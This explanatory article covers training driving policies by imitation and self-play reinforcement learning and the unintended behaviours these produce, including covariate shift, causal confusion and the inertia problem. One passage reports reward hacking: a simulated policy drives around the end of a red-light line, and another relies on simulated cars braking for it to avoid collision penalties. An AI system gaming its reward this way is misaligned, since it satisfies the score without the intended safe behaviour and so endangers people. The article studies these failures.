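# Imitation learning and self-play reinforcement learning for driving policies, and the unintended behaviours they produce

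## How a driving policy is trained

A driving policy is a function that turns what a car observes into steering and acceleration. Engineers can write this function as a set of rules or train a neural network instead. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error in a simulator, where a formula scores its driving. If the same network also drives all the other cars in the simulator, researchers call the method self-play.

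Both methods can produce competent drivers, but they also produce behaviour that nobody intended. For example, some networks predict a human's steering well but leave the road when they steer the car themselves, and some cars get past a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane. Knowing exactly what the training optimises makes most of this behaviour easier to understand.

### Observations and actions

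Most self-play policies receive the kind of list a perception system would produce, which describes the world as boxes and lines, rather than camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trains policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies observe the positions and speeds of the 63 closest objects, the 200 closest pieces of road, the car's own size and speed, and the next two waypoints on its route. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of 1,124 numbers, which describe the 31 nearest road users within 50 metres, up to 128 road segments, the car's own state and its destination.

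Every tenth of a second, the policy turns this list into an action. In the Tartu project, an action combines one of 13 steering angles, from 38 degrees left to 38 degrees right, with one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 metres per second squared. The network assigns a probability to each option. During training, the simulator draws the action at random according to those probabilities, because a policy that always did the same thing would never find anything better.

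### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It is ordinary supervised learning with the human's action as the right answer. The training data are pairs of an observation and the action that the human driver took at that moment, and training looks for the network weights that minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \tau_\phi(a_i \mid o_i).$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at recorded moment $i$, $a_i$ is what the human did, $N$ is the number of recorded moments, and $\phi$ is the network's weights. $\tau_\phi(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the human's action. The whole sum is the negative log-likelihood. It is small when the network gives the human's actions high probabilities and grows quickly when it gives them low ones.

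Suppose the recordings contain ten nearly identical moments in which a car approaches a light that has just turned yellow. The driver brakes in eight of them and keeps going in two. A network that gives each option a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 per moment. With 80% for braking and 20% for keeping going, the loss falls to 0.50, which is the minimum. With 99% for braking, it rises to 0.93. So cloning pushes the policy to match how often humans take each action, including how often they make mistakes.

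The formula has no term for what happens after the action. Two wrong predictions add the same amount to the loss if the network gave the human's action the same probability both times, even if one would have ended in a crash and the other would have had no noticeable effect.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded actions. It needs a simulator and a reward function, a formula that gives the policy a score at each step. Training looks for the weights that maximise

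$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

The policy with weights $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta$, the reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $T$ is the last step of the drive. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many drives, since the starting scenes and the policy's choices vary. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

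Cornelisse and colleagues use a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A careful drive that reaches its destination after 60 steps, or six seconds, receives a discounted reward of $0.99^{60}$, about 0.55. A hurried drive that takes 40 steps receives $0.99^{40}$, about 0.67. If the hurried style sometimes causes a crash at step 20, which ends the drive with a discounted penalty of 0.82, it still has the higher expected reward as long as it crashes in fewer than about 8% of drives.

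The discount and the size of the penalty produce this trade-off between two seconds and a collision, which nobody would choose. Cornelisse and colleagues note that policies trained with discounting generally tend to finish in as few steps as possible, whereas a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as fast as the car allows.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods in an early experiment. Their paper, *CARLA*, introduced an open-source simulator of city driving with realistic camera images and rule-following cars and pedestrians. They trained one network by imitation, on about 14 hours of human driving in the simulator. They trained another by reinforcement learning, without human driving data, for 10 million simulated steps, or roughly 12 days of continuous driving. Its reward added points for speed and progress towards the goal, and subtracted them for collision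 damage and for overlapping the pavement or the opposite lane. They had to choose these five terms and their weights, whereas the equivalent work in imitation learning is collecting the data.

Most of the self-play research uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO lets the current policy drive, estimates whether each action led to a better or worse outcome than usual for that situation, and then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. It also removes the benefit of shifting an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (20% in the settings of Cornelisse and colleagues), so that one lucky batch of drives doesn't change the policy too much.

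### Self-play

In self-play, the policy being trained drives all the cars in the simulation. The simulator might place 32 vehicles on a stretch of road and give each a destination. The same network computes an action for each vehicle from that vehicle's observation, and the next update uses the experience from all of them.

At the start of self-play, every agent drives almost at random. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, so the difficulty rises with the policy's skill and nobody has to design a series of lessons. Self-play also has the advantage of needing no recordings of how humans act, though it may still use them to a lesser extent. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, take their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from real recorded scenes.

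Self-play needs an enormous amount of simulated driving, which can now be generated quickly. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng et al., 2025) presents a simulator built for this purpose. It represents traffic as simple shapes and trains policies at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor, compared with about 2,000 for Nocturne, an earlier simulator in the same line of work. At PufferDrive's speed, the 10 million steps of the CARLA experiment would take about half a minute, although the comparison favours PufferDrive because it doesn't have to render camera images.

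Self-play became well known through games such as chess and Go. An important difference is that these games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, and driving is not. In a zero-sum game, if a perfect opponent can't exploit a strategy, an opponent with strange habits can't either, so practising against oneself prepares a player for unfamiliar opponents.

Drivers have different destinations, but all of them want to avoid a collision, so they have to coordinate. When two cars meet on an unmarked street, they pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. Each habit is a convention, which works as long as other drivers follow it too. A reward for arriving without a crash is the same under both conventions, so self-play can settle on either. The choice causes no problems during training, because every other car has the same habit, but it can cause a collision when the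 policy meets a driver who learned the other convention. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, unless the reward rules this out.

Researchers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning because human data can supply the missing conventions. They may train on the sum of the two objectives, fine-tune a cloned policy with reinforcement learning, or freeze a cloned policy and penalise the policy being trained for moving away from it.

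### Open loop and closed loop

Tests of a driving policy are either open-loop or closed-loop. In open loop, the car follows the recorded human drive whatever the policy outputs, and the test measures how close each output comes to what the human did. In closed loop, the policy's actions move the car and so change what the policy observes next. The same distinction applies to training, where behavioural cloning is open-loop and reinforcement learning is closed-loop.

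The gap between the two kinds of test can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a benchmark that combines 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator and a scoring system. They tested four simple planners on it, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, traffic replays its recording | Closed loop, traffic reacts |
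|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Rule: follow the lane, keep a safe distance | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Network trained on top-down images | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver's open-loop score, which measures how closely it resembles a human driver, is three times that of the hand-written rule, but the rule scores higher when each has to drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that the rule may have an unfair advantage in the last column, because the reacting traffic follows a similar rule. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the rule also scores higher when the traffic only replays its recording. The main cause is covariate shift, in which the network's own actions take it into situations that its training data do not contain.

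Open-loop scores can also make policies look more alike than they are. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned one policy from half an hour of human driving and another from 30 hours. On new recordings, the first policy's predictions were close to the human's action 87% of the time, and the second's 95%. In closed loop, the first reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 37% of scenes, and the second in 67%.

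### Who drives the other cars

A closed-loop test also depends on the surrounding traffic. The simplest option is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. These movements are realistic until the tested car does something the original driver did not do, because the replayed road users do not react to it. If the tested car brakes a little earlier than the original driver did, for example, a replayed car may hit it from behind. Benchmarks therefore often separately count at-fault collisions, which are those that their rules attribute to the tested car.

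Traffic that reacts usually follows the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for keeping one's distance from the car ahead. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a version that multiplies out to

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}.$$

Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v$ the current speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the gap that counts as safe. The exponent $\delta$ sets how gradually the car eases off as it nears its target speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until $v$ equals $v_0$. If the gap shrinks to half of what is safe, the last term grows to $4a$ and the car brakes at $3a$ or harder. The formula sets only the car's speed. The car steers along the middle of its lane or its recorded path, so IDM traffic is orderly and very predictable.

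The third possibility is learned traffic, in which another trained network drives the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues use both a model cloned from human recordings and policies from self-play. Such traffic reacts to other cars and can be far more varied than IDM, but it also has whatever errors its training left in it.

The choice of simulated traffic affects what a policy learns, as well as how it scores. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) present *Waymax*, a simulator from Waymo that replays or modifies scenes from the company's recorded driving data and runs entirely on the chips used for machine learning. They trained policies by reinforcement learning in either IDM traffic or log replay, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The policy trained in IDM traffic collided in 6.5% of episodes when tested in IDM traffic and in 25.2% when tested in log replay.

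Some of that increase occurs because replayed cars never brake for the learner. But the policy trained against replayed cars collided in only 8.7% of episodes in the same test. Fu and colleagues believe that the IDM cars made training too easy. IDM cars stop for the learner, so it has little reason to avoid them.

A policy that relies on other drivers to brake avoids the collision penalty without learning what the penalty was meant to teach. This is a mild form of reward hacking, which means collecting reward, or avoiding a penalty, in a way that the designers did not intend. The red-light trick is a plainer case. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane only, and the policy Sisask and colleagues trained sometimes drove around the end of it. A purely cloned policy that wanders off the road is not reward hacking, because it was trained without a reward.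 A self-play population that has settled on keeping left is not reward hacking either, because it earns its reward in the intended way, even though its convention is useless among people who keep right.

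## Policies that only copy human drivers

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only on situations that human drivers got themselves into. This causes two problems. The first is covariate shift, where the policy's own actions lead it into situations missing from its training data. The second is that the policy can predict the human's action from a cue that accompanies the action in the recordings but doesn't cause it. Researchers had described both problems by 2019, and both still affect how engineers train driving policies in 2026.

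### How small errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. Human drivers are rarely there, so the training data contain few examples of how to get back, and the policy's next prediction is likely to be a little worse. The car drifts further, to a position that is even rarer in the data. This problem is called covariate shift, and *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

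An informal version of the argument needs two numbers. Let $e$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the human in the situations that the human visits, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the drive. Each wrong action costs 1. In the worst case, the policy never finds its way back after its first error and gets every remaining step wrong. The first error falls on step $t$ with a probability of about $e$, and it then spoils the $T-t+1$ steps that are left. The expected cost is therefore about

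$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) = e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e\,T^2.$$

If the policy also knows what to do after an error, each error spoils only its own step, and the expected cost is $e\,T$.

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ (ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second), the policy that can't recover makes about 5 wrong moves on average, and the one that can recover makes 0.1. Ross and Bagnell's general upper limit is $e\,T^2$, or 10. If the drive lasts twice as long, the first figure roughly quadruples and the second doubles. An open-loop test can't distinguish the two policies, because both are wrong once in a thousand steps on the recorded drives.

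Mistakes in driving usually do less damage than in the worst case, so the formula gives an upper limit on the damage rather than a prediction of it. It still explains why a low error rate on recordings is weak evidence of good driving.

### Correcting the policy on its own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to collect examples in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first clones an expert in the usual way. The cloned policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats the process.

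Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate $e$ in the situations its own driving leads to has an extra cost of at most $u\,e\,T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$. But if one wrong action can put the car in a ditch, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over cloning disappears. A DAgger policy's $e$ may also be higher than the error rate a cloned policy achieves on tidy human driving, because the DAgger policy has to handle a wider range of situations.

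Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a linear function of the pixels. Cloning didn't improve with more human laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

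On a real road, DAgger would require letting a partly trained policy get into dangerous situations while a human worked out how to respond. Waymo's researchers looked for a way to avoid this.

### ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples of human driving, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the intended route, other road users as boxes, and the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds. It predicted the car's path for the next two seconds, which a separate controller turned into steering and acceleration. Even with this much data, a policy that only copied human drivers was not good enough. For example, it would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street or hit it.

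Bansal and colleagues therefore created synthetic examples of the mistakes missing from the human data. They took a recorded path, moved the car at the path's midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy would learn to recover from a swerve but not copy the swerve itself.

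Bansal and colleagues also added penalties for overlapping another road user, leaving the road or straying from the recorded route. On human data alone, a collision penalty soon stops having any effect, because a policy that imitates the recordings closely never overlaps anything in them. Some of the synthetic paths do run into other cars or off the road, so the penalties continue to affect training. The policy should not imitate those paths, so the team switched off the imitation terms for a random half of the examples.

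They added these changes one at a time and tested each version in 20 variations of several difficult scenes:

- When the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a curve, the cloned policy never recovered. With synthetic mistakes it recovered in half of the variations, and the full version recovered in all of them.
- When a parked car partly blocked the road, every version except the full one hit it about half the time. The full version hit it in 10% of the variations, some of which may have been impossible to solve at the given speed.
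- Behind a slow car, the full version was too aggressive in two variations. It tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

The synthetic mistakes helped against covariate shift, but the model could handle the parked car only when the penalties could override imitation. The full version drove better than the cloned one but was worse at predicting human paths in open loop. It later drove a real car through turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, and they expected that rare and highly interactive situations would need reinforcement learning. Waymo researchers later added reinforcement learning in a method called BC-SAC.

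A human who stops at a stop sign has already been slowing down for a few seconds, so a network that receives the car's past positions can predict the braking without using the sign. When the network drives, those positions result from its own actions, so nothing starts the braking and the car never stops. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues also removed the past positions from half of the training examples, where the network had to predict the braking from other inputs. The final policy behaved correctly in 20 scenes with and without a stop sign. All the versions they compared had this change, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed.

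### The inertia problem

The same kind of mistake can leave a car standing at a green light. Codevilla, López and colleagues named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In the CARLA simulator, they cloned a programmed expert that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so poor demonstrations can't explain the failure. Their network received a camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". It needed the speed to learn when to accelerate and brake.

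If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the data are recorded ten times per second, they contain 300 records of the car standing still. The driver stays off the accelerator in 299 of them and pulls away in the last. A network that learns "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right 299 times out of 300 without using the colour of the light. This rule does little harm in the recordings, because the expert always pulls away in the end. When the network drives, the rule keeps the car stationary after its first stop.

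Codevilla and colleagues trained on data from one town and tested on 25 routes per level of traffic, both in that town and in a new town with new weather. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision. They compared networks trained on 10 and on 100 hours of driving:

| Test | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
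| Training town and weather, no traffic | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town and weather, no traffic | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

With ten times as much data, the policy did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings, mostly because it ran out of time more often. Timeouts can have other causes, such as a wrong turn, but Codevilla and colleagues found that the share of drives in which the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds also rose with the amount of data. They believe that extra hours mostly add more of the same ordinary driving, which strengthens the misleading pattern faster than it adds variety. However, in the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%.

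Their remedy was to give the network a second task, estimating the car's speed from the camera image. This requires the image-processing part to detect visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so the policy can rely less on the speed it receives as a number. For networks trained on 10 hours of data, the second task raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% without traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but made almost no difference in regular traffic (54% and 56%). It only partly solved the problem, since the networks in the table already had this second task and the one trained on 100 hours still timed out in 42% of drives.

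Chance also affected which habits the policies learned. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same recordings and settings but different random seeds. One was more prone to hitting other cars from behind and the other often stopped when nothing was in its way, so the recordings were compatible with both habits.

### Causal confusion

This kind of failure is called causal confusion, and its typical symptom is that a policy drives worse when it receives more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose camera view includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions in the recordings very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after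 it has braked. If the designers cover the dashboard, the policy has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed a number on the screen that showed the expert's previous action. The policy trained on these images predicted the expert's actions in new recordings better than one trained on the ordinary images, but scored worse when it played.

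The same pattern appears in driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game GTA V. They compared two cloned networks that were identical except that one received the car's past positions. The network with this history had a lower prediction error on recordings (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio is unreliable.

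De Haan and colleagues link the two failures of cloning, arguing that covariate shift often causes harm because the policy relies on a wrong cue. The brake light and braking go together while a human drives, but once the policy drives, the light no longer reliably matches when the car should brake. A policy that relied only on the real causes of braking would be unaffected. DAgger can therefore help with both failures if the expert labels situations in which the cue and the right action disagree, such as a stationary car at a green light.

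De Haan and colleagues proposed a method that asks the expert far fewer questions than DAgger does. They trained one network to drive with any subset of its inputs hidden, then used a small number of expert answers or test drives to find out which subset gave the best driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common case, in which the misleading cue is the driver's own previous action, and calls it the copycat problem. Its method learns from recordings alone, without any test drives during training. A more recent remedy, *GABRIL* (2025), uses records of where humans look to direct a cloned policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

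### The same shortcuts in 2026

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, a developer of open driving models, describes a policy trained by imitation alone. Training used about 1,800 hours of public driving data and took less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI published the complete training recipe in November 2026, including data, code and failed experiments. The policy receives two front-camera images (one current and one from a second earlier), the car's speed, and up to three target points that mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The recipe is designed to deal with two obstacles, the copycat problem and target-point bias.

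KE:SAI describes the copycat problem in a moving car. In ordinary driving, the current speed predicts the next few seconds very well, so a policy can do well on the recordings by keeping its speed. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Relying on current speed also kept Codevilla's cars standing still.

A policy with target-point bias steers towards the target points instead of using the camera image to work out where the road goes. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found this bias in nearly all the leading policies on CARLA and concluded that it was critical to their progress there. A car that has drifted out of its lane gets back by heading for the next target point, which hides the effects of covariate shift as long as the points are in the right place. If a point lies off the road, the policy may steer the car off the road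 towards it.

KE:SAI's main remedy is to withhold both cues until the network has learned to manage without them. In the first of three training stages, the network learns only to recognise roads and objects. In the second, it learns to plan a path and receives the car's speed, but no target points. The third stage adds three target points, each hidden with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in $0.91^3$, or about 75%, of the examples, so the policy still has to rely on the camera most of the time. KE:SAI reports that this order works better than supplying target points from the start with the same amount of computing.

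Withholding the points creates a new problem at forks, where some recorded drivers go left and others go right. A network trained to minimise its average error would plan a path between the two. KE:SAI instead uses a diffusion model, which can learn both options and generate, from random noise, a path that follows one of them.

The second camera image is included to show motion. With only one image, the car's own speed would be the only clue to how the scene is changing. Two images also show how other cars are moving, unlike the record of the car's own past positions that made the driving worse in the GTA V result. They could still reveal the car's own speed, so adding the second image does not guarantee that the policy will avoid copying.

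In KE:SAI's own measurements, the policy performs about as well as the best published imitation-only policies on six benchmarks, using the same weights for all six. This is good evidence that the remedies are practical, but it doesn't show that the shortcuts are gone, because the other policies may have them too.

### What the human sees and the car does not

Even a policy that would respond to the right causes can fail if it can't observe them. A human driver may brake because of a horn, but if the car has no microphones, its data shows the human braking for no apparent reason. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference in perception the imitation gap. Its main example is a policy that has to drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The human in the recordings drives fast because they can see the road ahead. The car should slow down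 in fog, but no recording shows anyone doing so.

A small maze experiment isolates the problem. The expert always knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only the squares around itself and so has to search. Because the expert never searches, cloning it can't teach the learner how, even with more demonstrations of the same kind.

Grislain and colleagues then widened the gap artificially in the Waymax simulator. They trained policies to copy human drivers while observing everything in the recorded scene, only what lay within 4 or 6 metres, or everything but with an error in the car's own position. They compared each with a policy that was also trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for every step spent in a collision or off the road.

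With a 4-metre view, the penalty cut the share of drives that left the road from 7.3% to 4.2%, but the share with a collision stayed at 24.4%. With the full view, off-road drives fell from 8.2% to 6.9% and drives with a collision from 22.2% to 21.2%. Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap helps to explain why cloning needs a supplement. The maze results support this well, but the driving results are less clear. The purely cloned policy left the road more often with the full view than with a restricted one, even though restricting the view widens the gap and should make cloning worse. Each driving figure also averages only two training runs.

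When the expert is a program, engineers can narrow the gap by changing the expert. *LEAD* (2025) does this in CARLA, making the expert's driving depend on things the learner can also observe. This is not possible with existing recordings of human drivers. Cloning has nevertheless remained a strong method. Grislain and colleagues note that SMART, a cloned policy, led Waymo's public benchmark for simulated road users at the time.

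## Waymo's combination of imitation and reinforcement learning

A policy learns very little about accidents from cloning, because the human drivers it copies rarely have any. Reinforcement learning provides plenty of simulated accidents, but it needs a reward function that covers everything good driving involves. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined the two methods to offset these weaknesses. They called the combination BC-SAC, after behavioural cloning and soft actor-critic, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used instead of PPO. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were, to their knowledge, the first to apply such a combination to a large amount of real human driving.

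### The combined objective

BC-SAC looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)+\lambda\,C(\pi),\qquad C(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The first part, $J(\pi)$, is the expected discounted reward of ordinary reinforcement learning. The discount factor is 0.92, so a penalty eight steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The second part, $C(\pi)$, is the cloning term, averaged over the $N$ recorded moments, where $s_i$ is the situation and $a_i$ is the human's action. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts relative to reward.

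Soft actor-critic handles the first part with an additional network called the critic. The critic's output $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy is then trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}\right]+\lambda\,C(\pi).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so it keeps trying different ones. In practice, Lu and colleagues alternated between the two parts, with eight reinforcement-learning updates for every imitation update.

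The weight $\lambda$ is the same everywhere, but the imitation part covers only moments in the recordings, while the reinforcement-learning part covers any situation the policy reaches. The reward can therefore still correct the policy when covariate shift takes the car into a situation that isn't in the recordings.

### A reward for avoiding accidents

The reward has two terms, both based on distances in metres:

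$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\operatorname{clip}(-1-e,\,-2,\,0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest other vehicle, and $e$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car that passes 30 centimetres away from a parked van gets −0.7 at that step, and one that touches the van gets −1. A car 40 centimetres inside the road edge gets −0.6, and one that is a metre or more beyond the edge gets −2.

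This graded reward signals danger to the policy before an accident happens. Lu and colleagues found that it led to fewer accidents than a simpler reward of −1 for an accident and 0 otherwise.

The reward is zero everywhere else and never positive. It has no term for making progress, staying in lane, stopping at red lights or driving smoothly. Lu and colleagues left these out because they expected the policy to learn them from human drivers.

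### Grading scenes by difficulty

Most recorded driving contains little danger. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found that Waymo's car was the only moving road user in about half of a random sample of Waymo's recordings.

Bronstein and colleagues found the harder scenes using results that Waymo already had. Its engineers routinely test new planners, the programs that choose the car's path, by letting them drive in recorded scenes. The researchers used these results to train a network to predict from a recording whether a planner would cause a collision or near miss there. The training data contained 5,600 scenes with such an outcome and 80,000 without. It came from several planners, so that the network's scores would reflect the scene more than the weaknesses of one planner. When they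 used the scores to favour difficult scenes in imitation learning, the resulting policy had 15% fewer collisions than one trained on all the data, and it needed a tenth as much data.

Lu and colleagues used the same kind of model to rank 4 million ten-second segments. The hardest 1% gave them 40,000 segments for training and 1,200 for testing, and the hardest 10% gave them 400,000 and 19,000. The policies generally drove best after training on the hardest 10%.

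They used difficulty as a proxy for rarity, which is hard to measure directly. But an unusual road layout that Waymo's planners handle well gets a low difficulty score, so training on the hardest scenes may leave it out.

### Replayed traffic

The BC-SAC policy controls only one car, so this is not self-play. The rest of the traffic is replayed from logs in both training and testing.

Lu and colleagues chose log replay because it guarantees that the other road users move like humans. They expected imitation to keep the car close enough to the original drive for the replay to remain plausible, and they used short segments to limit divergence. But a policy trained this way can't learn that another driver might slow down to let it merge.

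### Results

Lu and colleagues counted a segment as a failure if the car collided or left the road at any point. They compared BC-SAC with soft actor-critic alone (SAC) and with two pure imitation methods, behavioural cloning (BC) and MGAIL. MGAIL trains the policy in closed loop, alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's drives from human ones. The policy learns to drive so that the network cannot tell them apart.

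The table shows failure rates after training on the hardest 10% of scenes, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance covered on the full test set relative to the human driver.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
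| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, 40% less often than SAC and 55% less often than behaviour cloning alone. SAC also swerved more and accelerated more abruptly than human drivers, while BC-SAC's distribution of actions was similar to theirs.

BC-SAC lost its advantage over MGAIL on the full test set. It failed slightly more often, but the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, as expected, since its reward has no term for progress. In a smaller experiment, adding a small progress reward made the car cover considerably more distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

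Strangely, BC-SAC failed more often on the full test set than on the hardest 10%. Training on hard scenes can't be the whole explanation, because a BC-SAC policy trained on all scenes also failed more often on the full set (3.35% against 2.88%). Slow driving may contribute, since a replayed car can run into a policy-driven car that lags behind its recorded position. SAC, which made the least progress, shows the pattern more strongly. The full test set also comes from different recordings, so the comparison is only approximate.

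### The failures that remained

Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 80 failures by hand, 40 for each method:

| Kind of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Entered another lane badly and collided | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed road user after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

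The sample contains the same number of failures for each method, so the table shows the mix of failure types rather than how often each method failed. Failures that the reward penalises directly, such as clipping objects and leaving the road, make up a much smaller share of BC-SAC's failures. Bad lane changes and collisions with replayed road users make up a larger share, large enough that BC-SAC had them more often despite its lower overall failure rate.

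Entering the wrong lane is a real driving error, but being hit by a replayed car is partly an artefact of the simulator, since a human driver in that car might have braked.

### Where neither part helps

Lu and colleagues propose using imitation to learn behaviour that is hard to write as a reward, such as driving naturally and following the conventions of the road. They add a reward to provide a training signal in dangerous situations that are rare in the demonstrations.

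Their results with less data support this. When they trained on the hardest 1% of scenes instead of the hardest 10%, the cloned policy's failure rate on the full test set rose from 3.64% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose only from 2.81% to 3.38%. However, BC-SAC's route progress fell from 88% to 75% on average and varied widely between training runs. With fewer demonstrations, BC-SAC mostly kept the safety that the reward covers but lost some of the progress that it had learned from humans.

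The combined method gives the policy little guidance where demonstrations are rare and the reward is zero. Suppose roadworks send the car through a layout that hardly appears in the recordings, and it ends up in an empty oncoming lane. It is more than a metre from any vehicle and from the road edge, so its reward is the same as in the correct lane. Unless the critic predicts an accident soon, it gives staying and returning about the same value, and the entropy term favours a policy that might do either. The car's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises from other scenes.

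The bad lane changes fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues attribute a small number of BC-SAC's failures to the lack of a reward for following traffic rules. But the sample is small, and the counts don't show whether demonstrations were rare in those scenes.

The test has a similar gap. Running a red light counts as a failure only if it leads to a collision or takes the car off the road, so a car can cross an empty junction on red and still pass. The single red-light failure in the table is therefore weak evidence of how often BC-SAC ran red lights.

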